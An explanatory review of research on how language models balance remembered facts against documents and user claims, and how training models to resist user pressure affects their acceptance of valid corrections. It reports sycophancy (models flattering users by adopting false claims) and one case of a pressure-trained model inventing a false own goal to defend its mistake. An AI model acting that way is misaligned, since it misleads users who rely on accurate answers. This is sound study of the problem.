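Xie and colleagues had already studied what happens when documents support both sides. GPT-4 kept its remembered answer 9% of the time when both of two passages contradicted it, 50% when two of three did, and 65% when one passage supported it and one contradicted it. They call this confirmation bias. Bayes' rule requires some of it, because two equally strong passages on opposite sides cancel out and the model should then fall back on what it believed before. But a few of the results are harder to justify. Llama2-7B kept its remembered answer 33% of the time when the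 passage supporting it came first and 83% when that passage came second. For ChatGPT, going from one passage to two on each side raised the figure from 43% to 63%, although the balance of evidence hadn't changed unless the added passages were stronger on one side.

### What the task asks for

Instructions don't always work as well as they did for Jeripity Venkata. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models the same conflicts in five kinds of task, from copying a sentence out of a passage to answering entirely from memory. Conflict made little difference to copying. When GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from memory, it was 89% accurate if the passage agreed with its belief and 34% accurate if the passage made a plausible case against it.

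An implausible passage reduced accuracy much less, to 72%. For example, if a model believes that a boulder from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradicting passage might attribute them to the pull of Mars, and an implausible one to a dance party. The questions came from collections in which each question has two or more acceptable answers, so a model that moves towards a well-argued alternative has disobeyed its instructions but hasn't necessarily believed something false.

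The opposite instruction, to rely only on the passage, was imperfect too. Under it, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim than when it agreed with the model's memory. The same tendency can distort research, because researchers often use one model to grade another. If a grader remembers Lindqvist as mayor, it may mark "Osei" wrong even when given the new article. Sun and colleagues saw enough such errors to switch to multiple-choice questions for every task except copying.

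### Familiar facts and confident models

Models hold on to well-known facts more firmly. Jeripity Venkata sorted questions by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page, a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data. When GPT-5.5 had given its own answer first, it accepted the false sentence for 95% of obscure subjects but only 71% of famous ones. For Llama 4 the figures were 85% and 54%, while Gemini's rate was nearly the same for both groups. When the models saw the document without answering first, fame made almost no difference except to Llama.

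*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured a model's certainty more directly, by the probability it assigned to its own answer before seeing a document. The lower that probability, the more often the model adopted the document's answer. The study also varied how far the document's answer was from the correct one. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. The correct figure is 30 mg. When documents gave other figures, the model accepted 30 and 45 mg but rejected 3 and 300 mg.

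Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models relied more on memory for frequently mentioned countries. The largest, Qwen3-32B, showed no such effect, perhaps because it had seen enough text to learn even rare facts well. Larger models generally relied more on memory, with a correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance. Training after the first stage had no consistent effect. It made the Qwen3 models give remembered answers 13 points less often and one group of Ministral models give them 21 points more often. Developers therefore can't assume that the balance between memory and documents found in one model family will carry over to another.

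It is sensible to give up a shaky belief before a firm one, but a well-known fact can still change. A president's name appears in far more training text than a small-town mayor's, so a stale belief about who is president may be harder to correct, even though it matters to more people. Augenstein's group gave models altered passages and found that they were less likely to accept a new answer about facts that change regularly than about facts that never change, which is the reverse of what a reader should do. Frequency of change also predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect on PopQA, but he measured change by counting edits to a subject's whole Wikidata entry, and most of his questions were about things that don't change, such as who directed a film.

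### How the claim is worded

Whether a false claim persuades a model can depend on its phrasing. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 1 to 30 billion parameters on roughly 3,500 false claims, each phrased in 19 ways. A model counted as persuaded only if it affirmed the false claim and denied the true one.

Claims attributed to an authority persuaded models more than average, while claims that the speaker hedged or attributed to someone's brother persuaded them less. This is reasonable, because those phrases indicate how reliable the claim is. But commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", emotional appeals, and sentences phrased as if for a small child were also unusually persuasive, even though they carry no such information. Suppositions ranked high too, though a model that is told to suppose something and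 answers accordingly may just be following the instruction.

The wording of the question can matter even more. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement fixed and changed only how they asked about it, such as by using a question-and-answer format or an unfinished sentence that began "Of course". In Qwen3-14B, this changed the rate at which the model gave its remembered answer by up to 95 percentage points. A figure for how often a model follows its context therefore means little without the exact prompt.

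### Models that overreact to new data

If models held on to their existing beliefs by default, we would expect them to do so when they know something about a subject and then receive a few noisy results. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. Each model had ten rounds to find the best combination of, for example, chemicals for a reaction. In each round, it chose a batch of experiments and saw their measured results, which came from existing data.

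The researchers had another model read the written reasoning and estimate how strongly the first model believed that each ingredient belonged in the best combination. They also inferred the first model's beliefs from the experiments it chose. The two estimates agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76.

To judge the beliefs, they used the fact that a rational agent can't predict which way its next piece of evidence will move it. If it expected to become more confident in an ingredient, it should already be more confident. Its current belief therefore shouldn't predict the next change:

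> change in belief = constant + M × belief before the change

For a rational agent, M is zero. If M is negative, strong beliefs tend to weaken later, which happens when a model jumps to a conclusion after one good result. If M is positive, beliefs keep moving in the direction they already leaned, which is a sign of entrenchment. Errors in measuring beliefs also push M below zero, so the researchers corrected for them.

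M was negative for every model, and a second measure, which compares how far the models' beliefs moved with how much their uncertainty fell, also showed overreaction. The first results moved beliefs about three times as far as later ones did. Hiding the names of the chemicals, or removing the chemistry altogether, made no real difference, so the models overreacted whether or not they had prior knowledge. They also kept choosing experiments close to those already in their context, even when the stated goal in their reasoning was to explore.

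Akke and colleagues note that earlier work with the same kind of measure found entrenchment, but in models that reasoned repeatedly about forecasts or academic papers without receiving new data. Their result also differs from that of Imran and colleagues, who found underreaction but presented the evidence as a sentence of text rather than a series of measurements.

So entrenchment isn't a general default. But the biochemical study doesn't show that models would readily drop a stale fact. The models had general ideas about chemistry but apparently hadn't memorised the best combinations, so they had no specific answer to give up. The results they received were also genuine measurements, so they had no reason to doubt the source.

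### True documents and wrong memories

Longpre, Du, Fouilhé and Jeripity Venkata all contradicted the models with false claims. Jeripity Venkata separated the questions that models had answered correctly without help from those they had got wrong, and found that Llama gave up its wrong answers more often than its correct ones (83% against 57%). But the document was false in both groups, so Llama was often replacing one error with another. None of these experiments can detect entrenchment, because none gives a mistaken model good evidence against its answer.

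*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models correct a wrong answer when a document contradicts it. The researchers asked several small and medium-sized models questions from six collections, kept only the questions the models got wrong, and then supplied a real passage containing the correct answer. For instance, one model answered that Nikola Tesla had caught malaria in 1873, and it was given a passage saying that he had caught cholera. Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B kept their wrong answers between 0.1% and 6.2% of the time. Llama2-7B and Mixtral gave the correct answer in about 77% of cases on average, and most of their remaining errors were new wrong answers, so misreading the passage was a much bigger problem than sticking to the original answer.

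Wu and colleagues measured both errors on the same models, using about 1,300 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. The second and third columns below cover questions where the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, and the fourth covers the reverse.

| Model | Followed a true document | Kept its wrong memory | Followed a false document | True minus false |
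|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90% | 4% | 31% | 59 points |
| Claude Sonnet | 88% | 5% | 40% | 48 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86% | 7% | 49% | 37 points |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 4% | 61% | 30 points |
| Llama-3 | 79% | 4% | 53% | 26 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 6% | 63% | 22 points |

These models from 2024 accepted false documents far more often than they rejected true ones. Claude Opus followed half as many false documents as GPT-4o and accepted just as many true ones, so a model can resist more false documents without rejecting more true ones.

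In ordinary use, memory and documents can be right about equally often when they conflict. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites a study of results from a commercial search engine, where the model was right in 47.4% of its conflicts with the retrieved text. The paper argues that a system needs an estimate of how often documents are right in its setting. It recommends an estimate of 0.9 or higher where documents are usually newer and more authoritative than the model's memory.

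The reassuring figures from Kortukov and Wu may not apply to stale beliefs. Many of the wrong answers were probably guesses, as in the Knowledgeable-R1 experiments, and Wu and colleagues included recent news that a model couldn't have known. Swapped names and invented passages don't reproduce a confident belief that has gone stale either. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test built on Vietnam's 2025 reform of its local government, comes closer because each of its passages was true at its date. All these experiments are also easier than ordinary use, because they give the model the contradicting document. *BlindToChange* (2026) instead tests whether a model suspects that its memory is out of date and looks for the change.

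Kortukov and colleagues also found that a model is more likely to keep its wrong answer if that answer appears in the passage. Earlier experiments with swapped names couldn't show this, because the swap removes the remembered answer from the text. Real news reports often include the outdated answer. An article about Osei's victory would very likely name Lindqvist as the mayor he defeated.

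## What training against yielding does to genuine corrections

To tell whether training against yielding makes a model worse at accepting corrections, researchers need to measure both behaviours in the same model before and after the training. Ma and colleagues did this with four small open-weight models. The training often lowered the rate at which models accepted corrections, by about 50 percentage points in the worst case. In other cases it improved both behaviours.

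### Four models and three kinds of training

The questions came from PopQA, which Xie and colleagues also used, and three other collections. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, EX-FEVER contains claims to judge true or false, and AQuA contains algebra problems with five possible answers. Each model answered a question and then received a second message. If its answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" If its answer was wrong, the message contained a note supporting the right one, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article or a worked solution. The researchers presented each note both as a "reference note" and as the user's own claim, beginning "I think".

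The table shows each model's average across the four collections before any extra training.

| Model | Yielded to bare pressure | Updated on a reference note | Updated on the same note as a user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models gave up right answers for no reason more often than they corrected wrong answers when given the evidence. Qwen3 was much more selective about when to change its answers.

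On TruthfulQA, the models corrected only 7% to 17% of their mistakes after reading a reference note, well below the averages. With some of these notes, the model has to work out the answer. For example, one question is which country is the smallest with an area of at least one square mile. The answer is Nauru. The note gives the areas of Nauru and Monaco, and the model has to notice that Monaco is too small to count.

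Ma and colleagues then gave three copies of each model preference training, using pairs of better and worse replies. One copy learned to keep right answers under pressure, another to correct wrong answers when given evidence, and the third trained on both sets of pairs. The researchers tested all the copies on new questions.

### What the models lost

The next table shows how training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist pressure changed its behavior. The starting rates come from the questions used to build the training data, but the changes were measured on separate test questions, so adding the two gives only a rough final rate.

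| Collection | Yielding: start | Yielding: change | Updating, reference note: start | Updating, reference note: change | Updating, user's claim: start | Updating, user's claim: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 44% | −27 | 16% | 0 | 19% | −3 |
| PopQA | 60% | −42 | 68% | +10 | 62% | +11 |
| EX-FEVER | 91% | −33 | 80% | −54 | 56% | −49 |
| AQuA | 87% | −26 | 80% | −18 | 78% | −53 |

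EX-FEVER is the clearest case of harm. Yielding fell by 32.9 points, but updating fell by 53.7 points when the correction was a reference note and by 48.9 points when it was a user's claim. After training, the model kept roughly 74% of its wrong answers when a reference note contradicted them, but only roughly 42% of its right answers when a user challenged them without evidence.

Some of that lost updating may never have been a response to evidence. When there are only two possible answers, a model that switches whenever anyone objects will correct every challenged mistake, whether or not it uses the evidence in the note. The untrained Llama switched 91% of its right answers when challenged without evidence, so it probably made many of its corrections without using the evidence either. Ma and colleagues didn't test how many by challenging its wrong answers without evidence. Even so, a model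 that ignores a correct note about three times in four is unreliable, regardless of why it accepted such notes before.

The clearest counter-example is PopQA, where yielding fell by 41.9 points, more than on EX-FEVER, while updating rose by 9.6 points with a reference note and 11.3 with a user's claim. So a model can learn to resist pressure without becoming worse at accepting corrections.

On AQuA, updating fell by 18 points when the worked solution came as a reference note and by 53 when the same solution came from the user. The pressure messages and the user's notes both begin with "I think", so the model may have learned to discount whatever follows those words. If so, a resident of Eastmere who carefully explained the election result might be less likely to change the model's answer than an unsigned note would be.

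Training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and collection. Ma and colleagues found a trade-off in 9 of those 12, but they count any decline in either of the two updating measures, however small. Llama-3.1's 3-point loss on TruthfulQA counts, although it amounts to about two questions. So does Llama-3.2's 1.2-point loss on PopQA, even though its updating on reference notes rose by 5 points there.

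With reference notes, the median change in updating was a loss of about 3 points. Updating fell by 18 points or more in 4 of the 12 combinations and didn't fall at all in 5. All four large losses were in Llama models on EX-FEVER or AQuA. The harm can therefore be severe, but it depends heavily on the model and the task.

The other four combinations all involved Qwen3, which yielded 4.5 to 17.4 points *more* after training against pressure. It had little room to improve, since it yielded only 4% of the time on AQuA and 6% on PopQA before training. When the researchers instead trained it to imitate the better reply in each pair, its yielding fell on three of the four collections, so the problem probably lies in the training method, not the examples. Across all four models, this simpler training produced trade-offs about as often as the original method, in 9 of 13 successful combinations. The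 worst case was milder, with Llama-3.1 losing about 10 points of updating on EX-FEVER instead of about 50, but its yielding also fell by only 10.5 points.

### Training on both kinds of example

Training on both sets of pairs still produced a trade-off in 7 of the 16 combinations (one with Llama-3.1, two with Llama-3.2, one with Gemma and three with Qwen3). Ma and colleagues stress this failure, but joint training did very well for Llama-3.1 on EX-FEVER, where training against pressure had done the most harm. Yielding fell by 26.4 points, while updating rose by 0.9 points with reference notes and 9.7 with users' claims. Adding examples of good corrections prevented the loss of about 50 points in updating and kept four-fifths of the improvement in resistance.

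The remaining failures might also depend on the mix of examples. Pairs that taught resistance made up 19% to 30% of the joint training data for the Llama and Gemma models, but 56% for Qwen3. The researchers tried only one mix for each model, so it is unclear whether another would have removed the other trade-offs.

Good results after joint training don't prove that a model has learned to judge evidence. All the notes supported the right answer, so the model could do well just by checking whether a message came with a note. For TruthfulQA, another language model wrote the training notes after seeing the right answer, although the test notes came from Wikipedia.

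*Resist and Update* (2026) found that a model trained only to resist pressure kept its answer every time when the user applied pressure in unfamiliar wording, but it updated on evidence only 1% of the time. Training the model both to resist pressure and to update on evidence could fix this for familiar kinds of message, but the model showed signs of having memorised their templates.

### Persuasion-balanced training

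Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal had already tried to teach both skills together in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They produced their training data by having two small models argue about trivia questions:

1. Each model answers the question without seeing the other's answer, which makes disagreement more likely.
2. The models take turns to reply. At some turns, a model writes several attempts to persuade the other, using logic, emotion or claims of expertise. At others, it writes one reply under instructions to agree and another under instructions never to change its answer.
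3. Every reply starts a new branch of the conversation, which ends when the models agree or after four turns.
4. A program scores each reply by whether its answer is correct and by what happens later in the conversation.

> score of a reply = (1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0) + the scores of all direct replies to it

When two replies to the same message give different answers, the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred reply in a training pair. So a reply such as "I disagree" can be preferred for leading to the right answer later.

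Persuasion-balanced training uses equal numbers of pairs that teach a model to resist persuasion and pairs that teach it to accept persuasion. The researchers also trained other copies of the model only to resist or only to accept, then tested every copy on new dialogues. In half of these, the model had given a right answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the model had given a wrong answer and the other speaker argued for the right one. The figures are the percentage of dialogues in which the model ended with the right answer.

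| | Untrained | Accept-only | Resist-only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, should keep its answer | 25 | 21 | 65 | 53 |
| Mistral-7B, should change its answer | 66 | 63 | 22 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, should keep its answer | 27 | 28 | 55 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, should change its answer | 59 | 57 | 19 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, should keep its answer | 55 | 42 | 51 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, should change its answer | 62 | 66 | 14 | 69 |

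Resist-only training made the two smaller models at least twice as good at keeping right answers, but cut their acceptance of correct challenges by about two-thirds. After this training, the 70-billion-parameter model accepted a correct challenge only 14% of the time. Balanced training improved both resistance and acceptance for the Llama models. For Mistral, it greatly improved resistance but lowered acceptance by about 6 points. Accept-only training mostly made the largest model more likely to accept wrong answers.

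In one dialogue, a model had claimed that only Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. The other speaker replied, correctly, that Martin Peters had also scored. The resist-only model defended its mistake with a made-up claim that Peters's goal was an own goal by the German player Helmut Haller. The balanced model accepted the correction.

Balanced training also helped when the challenge contained no argument. Without this training, the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40% when it was asked whether it was sure, whereas the balanced version stayed at 73%. On a separate test of persuasive misinformation, the share of false claims this model adopted fell from 61% to 23% with balanced training. Mistral's share fell only from 44% to 42%, although resist-only training had reduced it to 17%. Balanced training can therefore protect a model less against falsehoods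 than resist-only training does.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also studied what determined whether the balanced 8-billion-parameter Llama switched answers. They could predict its choice with about 96% accuracy from the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference.

That is a good strategy for trivia, because the right answer usually appeared in the model's training data and so looks plausible once someone mentions it. It could fail badly on news. If a model's training data ends before Osei takes office, his name will look like an unlikely answer to a question about the mayor, even when the report naming him is reliable. The balanced test doesn't measure this because all its questions are about established facts.

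### Stubbornness or general damage?

A trained model may fail to accept a correction because it has learned to resist challenges, or because the training has damaged it more broadly. Resist-only training clearly did some such damage. The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy before any challenge fell from 73% to 44%, and it varied widely between training runs because some runs produced a model that refused to answer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy fell from 62% to 32%. So the low acceptance rates are partly due to this damage.

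But damage alone can't explain the results for the two smaller models, because they became much better at keeping right answers while becoming worse at accepting correct challenges. The largest model's acceptance of correct challenges fell from 62% to 14%, but it became no better at keeping right answers, so its result is weaker evidence of stubbornness.

Ma and colleagues found that training against pressure lowered Llama-3.1's accuracy on unchallenged questions by 7.1 points on EX-FEVER and 5.7 on AQuA. These losses are too small to explain a 50-point fall in updating. However, answering a single question doesn't test whether a model can still read and use a note in a second message.

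The copies trained *for* updating are a better comparison. On EX-FEVER, even these became worse at using reference notes in three of the four models, losing 12.5 points for Llama-3.1, 15.5 for Llama-3.2 and 9.7 for Gemma. Since their training rewarded using evidence, losses of this size look like a side effect of the training process. Llama-3.2 lost only slightly more, 18 points, after training against pressure, which is weak evidence of stubbornness. Stubbornness is a more likely explanation for Llama-3.1, which lost 54 points.

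Developers can try to limit general damage from training against yielding by also rewarding right answers to ordinary questions. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) describes a training set that includes such questions alongside examples of resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones.

### Looking for a cause inside the models

Ma and colleagues suspected that yielding and updating depend on the same parts of a model. They estimated how much each neuron's and attention head's response to a second message moved the model between the right and the wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that most influenced yielding were also among the 50 that most influenced updating, depending on the model. Two random selections of 50 neurons would share almost none. For attention heads, the two top-50 lists had 26 to 35 in common.

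To check that these parts matter, the researchers copied the parts' activations from a conversation with a second message into one without it. On PopQA, copying the top 5,000 reproduced 63% to 85% of the message's effect. They also compared the average direction in which pressure moved the activations with the average direction in which evidence moved them. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged between 0.40 and 0.84 across the models and collections. A value of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

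This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. Both directions come from comparing a conversation that has a second message with one that doesn't, so any effect of receiving another message appears in both. Neurons that help the model choose between two answers would also rank highly for both behaviours, whatever prompted the choice. Testing a neutral second message, such as a request to repeat the answer, would show how much overlap to expect from a second message alone.

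In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found a similarity of 0.785 between the directions for abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones. He withdrew the measurement because he still got values of 0.6 to 0.9 after randomly shuffling the labels on his examples. Ma and colleagues calculate their directions differently, so this flaw may not affect their scores, but the scores need a similar check.

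Ma and colleagues also tried to change the two behaviours separately by adding these directions to a model's activations while it answered TruthfulQA questions. They called a setting selective if yielding didn't rise and both measures of updating improved. Only 5 of 36 settings were selective at first, but 10 were after they removed the part the two directions shared. The best result, for Gemma, cut yielding by 10.3 points and raised updating by 6.2 and 9.9 points. That setting still included the shared part. Other gains were tiny. Out of 120 questions, Llama-3.2's best setting saved two right answers and added one correction under each presentation of the note. The researchers present this as a preliminary trial, not a method developers could use.

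### Giving models room to reason

Some of the trade-off may come from making models answer too quickly. Lee told small models, without giving any evidence, that their answer seemed wrong and asked whether they were sure. With replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, so its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. A limit of 1,024 tokens mostly gave it time to find its own mistakes. It corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

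Whether a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If it corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *k* of its right ones, a challenge raises its accuracy only when

> initial accuracy < c ÷ (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the threshold is about 76%, above its initial accuracy of 66%. A model that is nearly always right has more correct answers to lose by reconsidering, so developers have more reason to make it resist bare challenges.

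Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained three 7-billion-parameter models to reason before answering, rewarding each step that made the right answer more certain (*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*). They then took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had a user suggest the right answer while admitting to being unsure. The models trained to reason accepted 65% to 80% of these suggestions, while models trained on synthetic examples, as in the work of Wei and colleagues, accepted 27% to 47%.

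Models given the reasoning training were also better at resisting errors. When users stated something false, Qwen2.5 answered correctly 50% of the time after this training and 22% after training on synthetic examples. These results are encouraging, but an unsure user offers little evidence, so rejecting their suggestion isn't always a mistake. The comparison also lacks an acceptance rate for untrained models that answer without reasoning first.

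In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 open-weight models that several other models all disagreed with them. Prompts that made the models better at resisting the group when it was wrong also made them less willing to accept its answer when it was right. On a broad set of exam questions, the strongest published prompt raised resistance by 7.9 points but lowered acceptance by 15.3. Asking the models to reason first raised resistance by 7.2 points and acceptance by 9.6 in subjects where they could work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, but had no clear effect in subjects that depend on recall.

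A model can't deduce who won an election in Eastmere, so reasoning alone probably won't help it there. It would need an independent source, such as a web search. Hussain and Nielbo expect such a check to improve both behaviours, but they haven't tested this.

### What is known about frontier models

The models in these training experiments had 3 to 70 billion parameters, and all are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Studies of frontier models have compared finished products instead of measuring one model before and after it was trained against yielding.

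The best of these models resist unsupported objections well, at least on some tasks. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), which uses engineering problems, a student presents a correct solution but insists that it is wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 confirmed the solution 92.5% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 98.5%. This part of the benchmark does not measure whether models accept valid corrections.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged models' right and wrong answers to arithmetic problems that required following a short program through many steps. Under most of the polite challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 redid the calculation in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% when nobody challenged it. Between 85% and 94% of those recalculations ended with the right answer, and the model gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched answers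 without showing new work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

At least one large commercial model can be selective about which corrections it accepts when it can check its answer. But Shapira and colleagues found that frontier models that yield less to users also tend to update less on reliable sources. Neither result shows what training against yielding did, because finished models differ in many other ways. To isolate its effect, researchers would need to compare two versions of a frontier model that differ only in this training, and test how each responds to pressure without evidence and to good evidence.

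## Whether yielding to users and accepting corrections are one behaviour

Training a model to resist pressure sometimes makes it worse at accepting corrections. Whether developers can avoid this depends partly on why models give in to users. Models may have learned to please people, in which case developers could discourage that without making them less willing to accept corrections. Or they may give too much weight to almost any claim they read, in which case a user's mistake and a true correction affect them in much the same way.

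On the *approval account*, human raters tended to prefer replies that agreed with the user, so training on their ratings taught models to agree. Shapira and colleagues defend an *over-weighting account* in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They argue that models revise their answers in response to claims from many sources, and that sycophancy occurs when a user's unsupported claim moves a model further than Bayes' rule would justify. In their pure forms, the accounts make different predictions:

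| | Approval account | Over-weighting account |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the user makes the claim | The model yields less | It depends on how reliable the source seems |
| The user will never see the answer | The model yields less | No difference |
| Developers train the model to resist users | It still accepts corrections from other sources | It accepts fewer corrections, unless the training also rewards accepting good ones |

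Both accounts could be partly true, because one explains how the behaviour arose and the other describes what the trained model does. Raters who liked agreement might have made models more responsive to all kinds of claims.

### What raters reward

Many chatbots go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a *reward model* learns to predict which reply they would prefer, and training pushes the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process increases agreement with false beliefs. In the idealised case they analyse, training changes the probability of each reply according to its reward, r:

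> probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(β × r)

Here β measures how strongly training favours higher-reward answers. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. Agreement then rises to 40% if β is 1 and to 65% if β is 2. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time at first, a β of 2 would raise that to 7%. A modest bias among raters can therefore have a large effect where the model is unsure and a much smaller one where it is confident.

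The researchers also checked whether real reward models have this bias. For each question in which a user stated a false belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. This fits an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer replies matching the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

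They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false belief. In theory, this leaves agreement with true beliefs alone, as the approval account gives reason to hope. But someone has to decide which beliefs are false. If the labels come from people or models with outdated information, training will also penalise a model for correctly agreeing that Osei is mayor.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how much each reply in three public collections of ratings agreed with the user. The table compares the reply that raters preferred with the one they rejected.

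| Collection | Preferred reply agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | More minus less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Raters often favoured agreement where it was appropriate, with a gap of about 14 points in the first two collections when the user made a valid factual claim. But Chatbot Arena also had a gap of 23 points on mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, while Community Alignment had a gap of 2 points in the opposite direction. Raters therefore don't generally want flattery, although some reward it on some subjects.

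These results weaken the approval account but don't refute it, because training can amplify a small gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that raters who reward agreement with correct users may still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general. A model could learn this even if every rater cared only about the truth.

### Changing who makes the claim

Shapira and colleagues tested the over-weighting account on four frontier models, two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) and two from OpenAI (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6). They used difficult multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. To each question they added a sentence supporting a wrong answer, chosen because another model found it the most plausible of the wrong options. They kept that answer fixed and changed who was said to support it:

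- the user ("I believe the answer is...");
- an unnamed third party, such as a friend of the user;
- a professor or other expert;
- a textbook or other reference work;
- several independent sources that agreed;
- a lookup tool that the model itself called.

Models often adopted the wrong answer whoever supported it, and apparently credible sources persuaded them far more often than the user did. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt said it had been right more of the time (20%, 50% or 90%). The lookup tool was especially persuasive, but most models were nearly as likely to adopt the wrong answer when the user merely reported that the tool had returned it.

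In another test, the user supported one wrong answer and a more credible source supported a different one. When models changed their answers, they chose the source's answer more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. This is hard to explain if the models mainly tended to agree with the user.

The user still has some special influence, because the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Atwell and colleagues also found that a user's stated belief shifted models' probabilities substantially, and much more than the same belief from a third party did. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports more sycophancy when a false claim begins "I believe" than when it begins "They believe".

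*When Truth Is Overridden* also found that a user's claimed expertise made little difference, whereas experts had a strong effect in the newer experiments. These results may be compatible, because the newer experiments attributed the claim to an outside expert, while the earlier study varied how expert the user claimed to be. A model might be swayed by a claim attributed to a professor but not by a user who says they are one. The studies also used different models, so the contrast could have other causes.

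Personal details can increase agreement too. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation also raised it, even when it came from a different person, whereas a long piece of analytical text slightly lowered it. A profile usually provides no evidence that the user's claim is true, so over-weighting evidence can't easily explain its effect, and the models seem to respond partly to the social setting.

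### Hiding the answer from the user

A model that agrees with users to win their approval has no reason to agree when they can't see its answer. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases, they told the models that the score depended only on factual accuracy. The user's false claim shifted the models' answers by similar amounts in both cases.

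The models might have ignored the instructions about who would see the answer, so the researchers gave them a second task in which the audience mattered. In one version, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while SAFE earned 0.4 points either way. This task and some comprehension questions confirmed that the models understood who would see their answers and could act on that information.

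The result is good evidence that models do not deliberately tell users what they want to hear while keeping a different answer for the grader. It is weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from, because a model that learned to agree from raters who rewarded agreement might still agree when there is nobody to please. Telling the models that only accuracy counted may also have reduced any attempt to please the user in both conditions.

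### Less sycophantic models also accept fewer corrections

Shapira and colleagues next added questions that the models had answered wrongly, and had the user or a credible source support the right answer, so half of the suggestions were now right. The table shows how often two of the models adopted the suggestions.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
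|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Half of the suggestions from credible sources were right, so a model that always recognised the right answer would adopt half of them. Opus 5 adopted only 27%, which means it rejected at least 46% of the right ones. Sonnet 5 has the opposite problem, since it must have adopted at least 96% of the wrong answers that credible sources supported. An ordinary test of sycophancy would make Opus 5 look much better.

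Sonnet 5's mistakes are partly excusable, because a model has good reason to trust a source that the prompt describes as reliable. But Sonnet 5 had much less reason to adopt 78% of the user's unsupported suggestions. Opus 5 treated the source and the user almost alike, with a difference of only 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. These averages combine correct and incorrect suggestions, so they don't show how well either model distinguished correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

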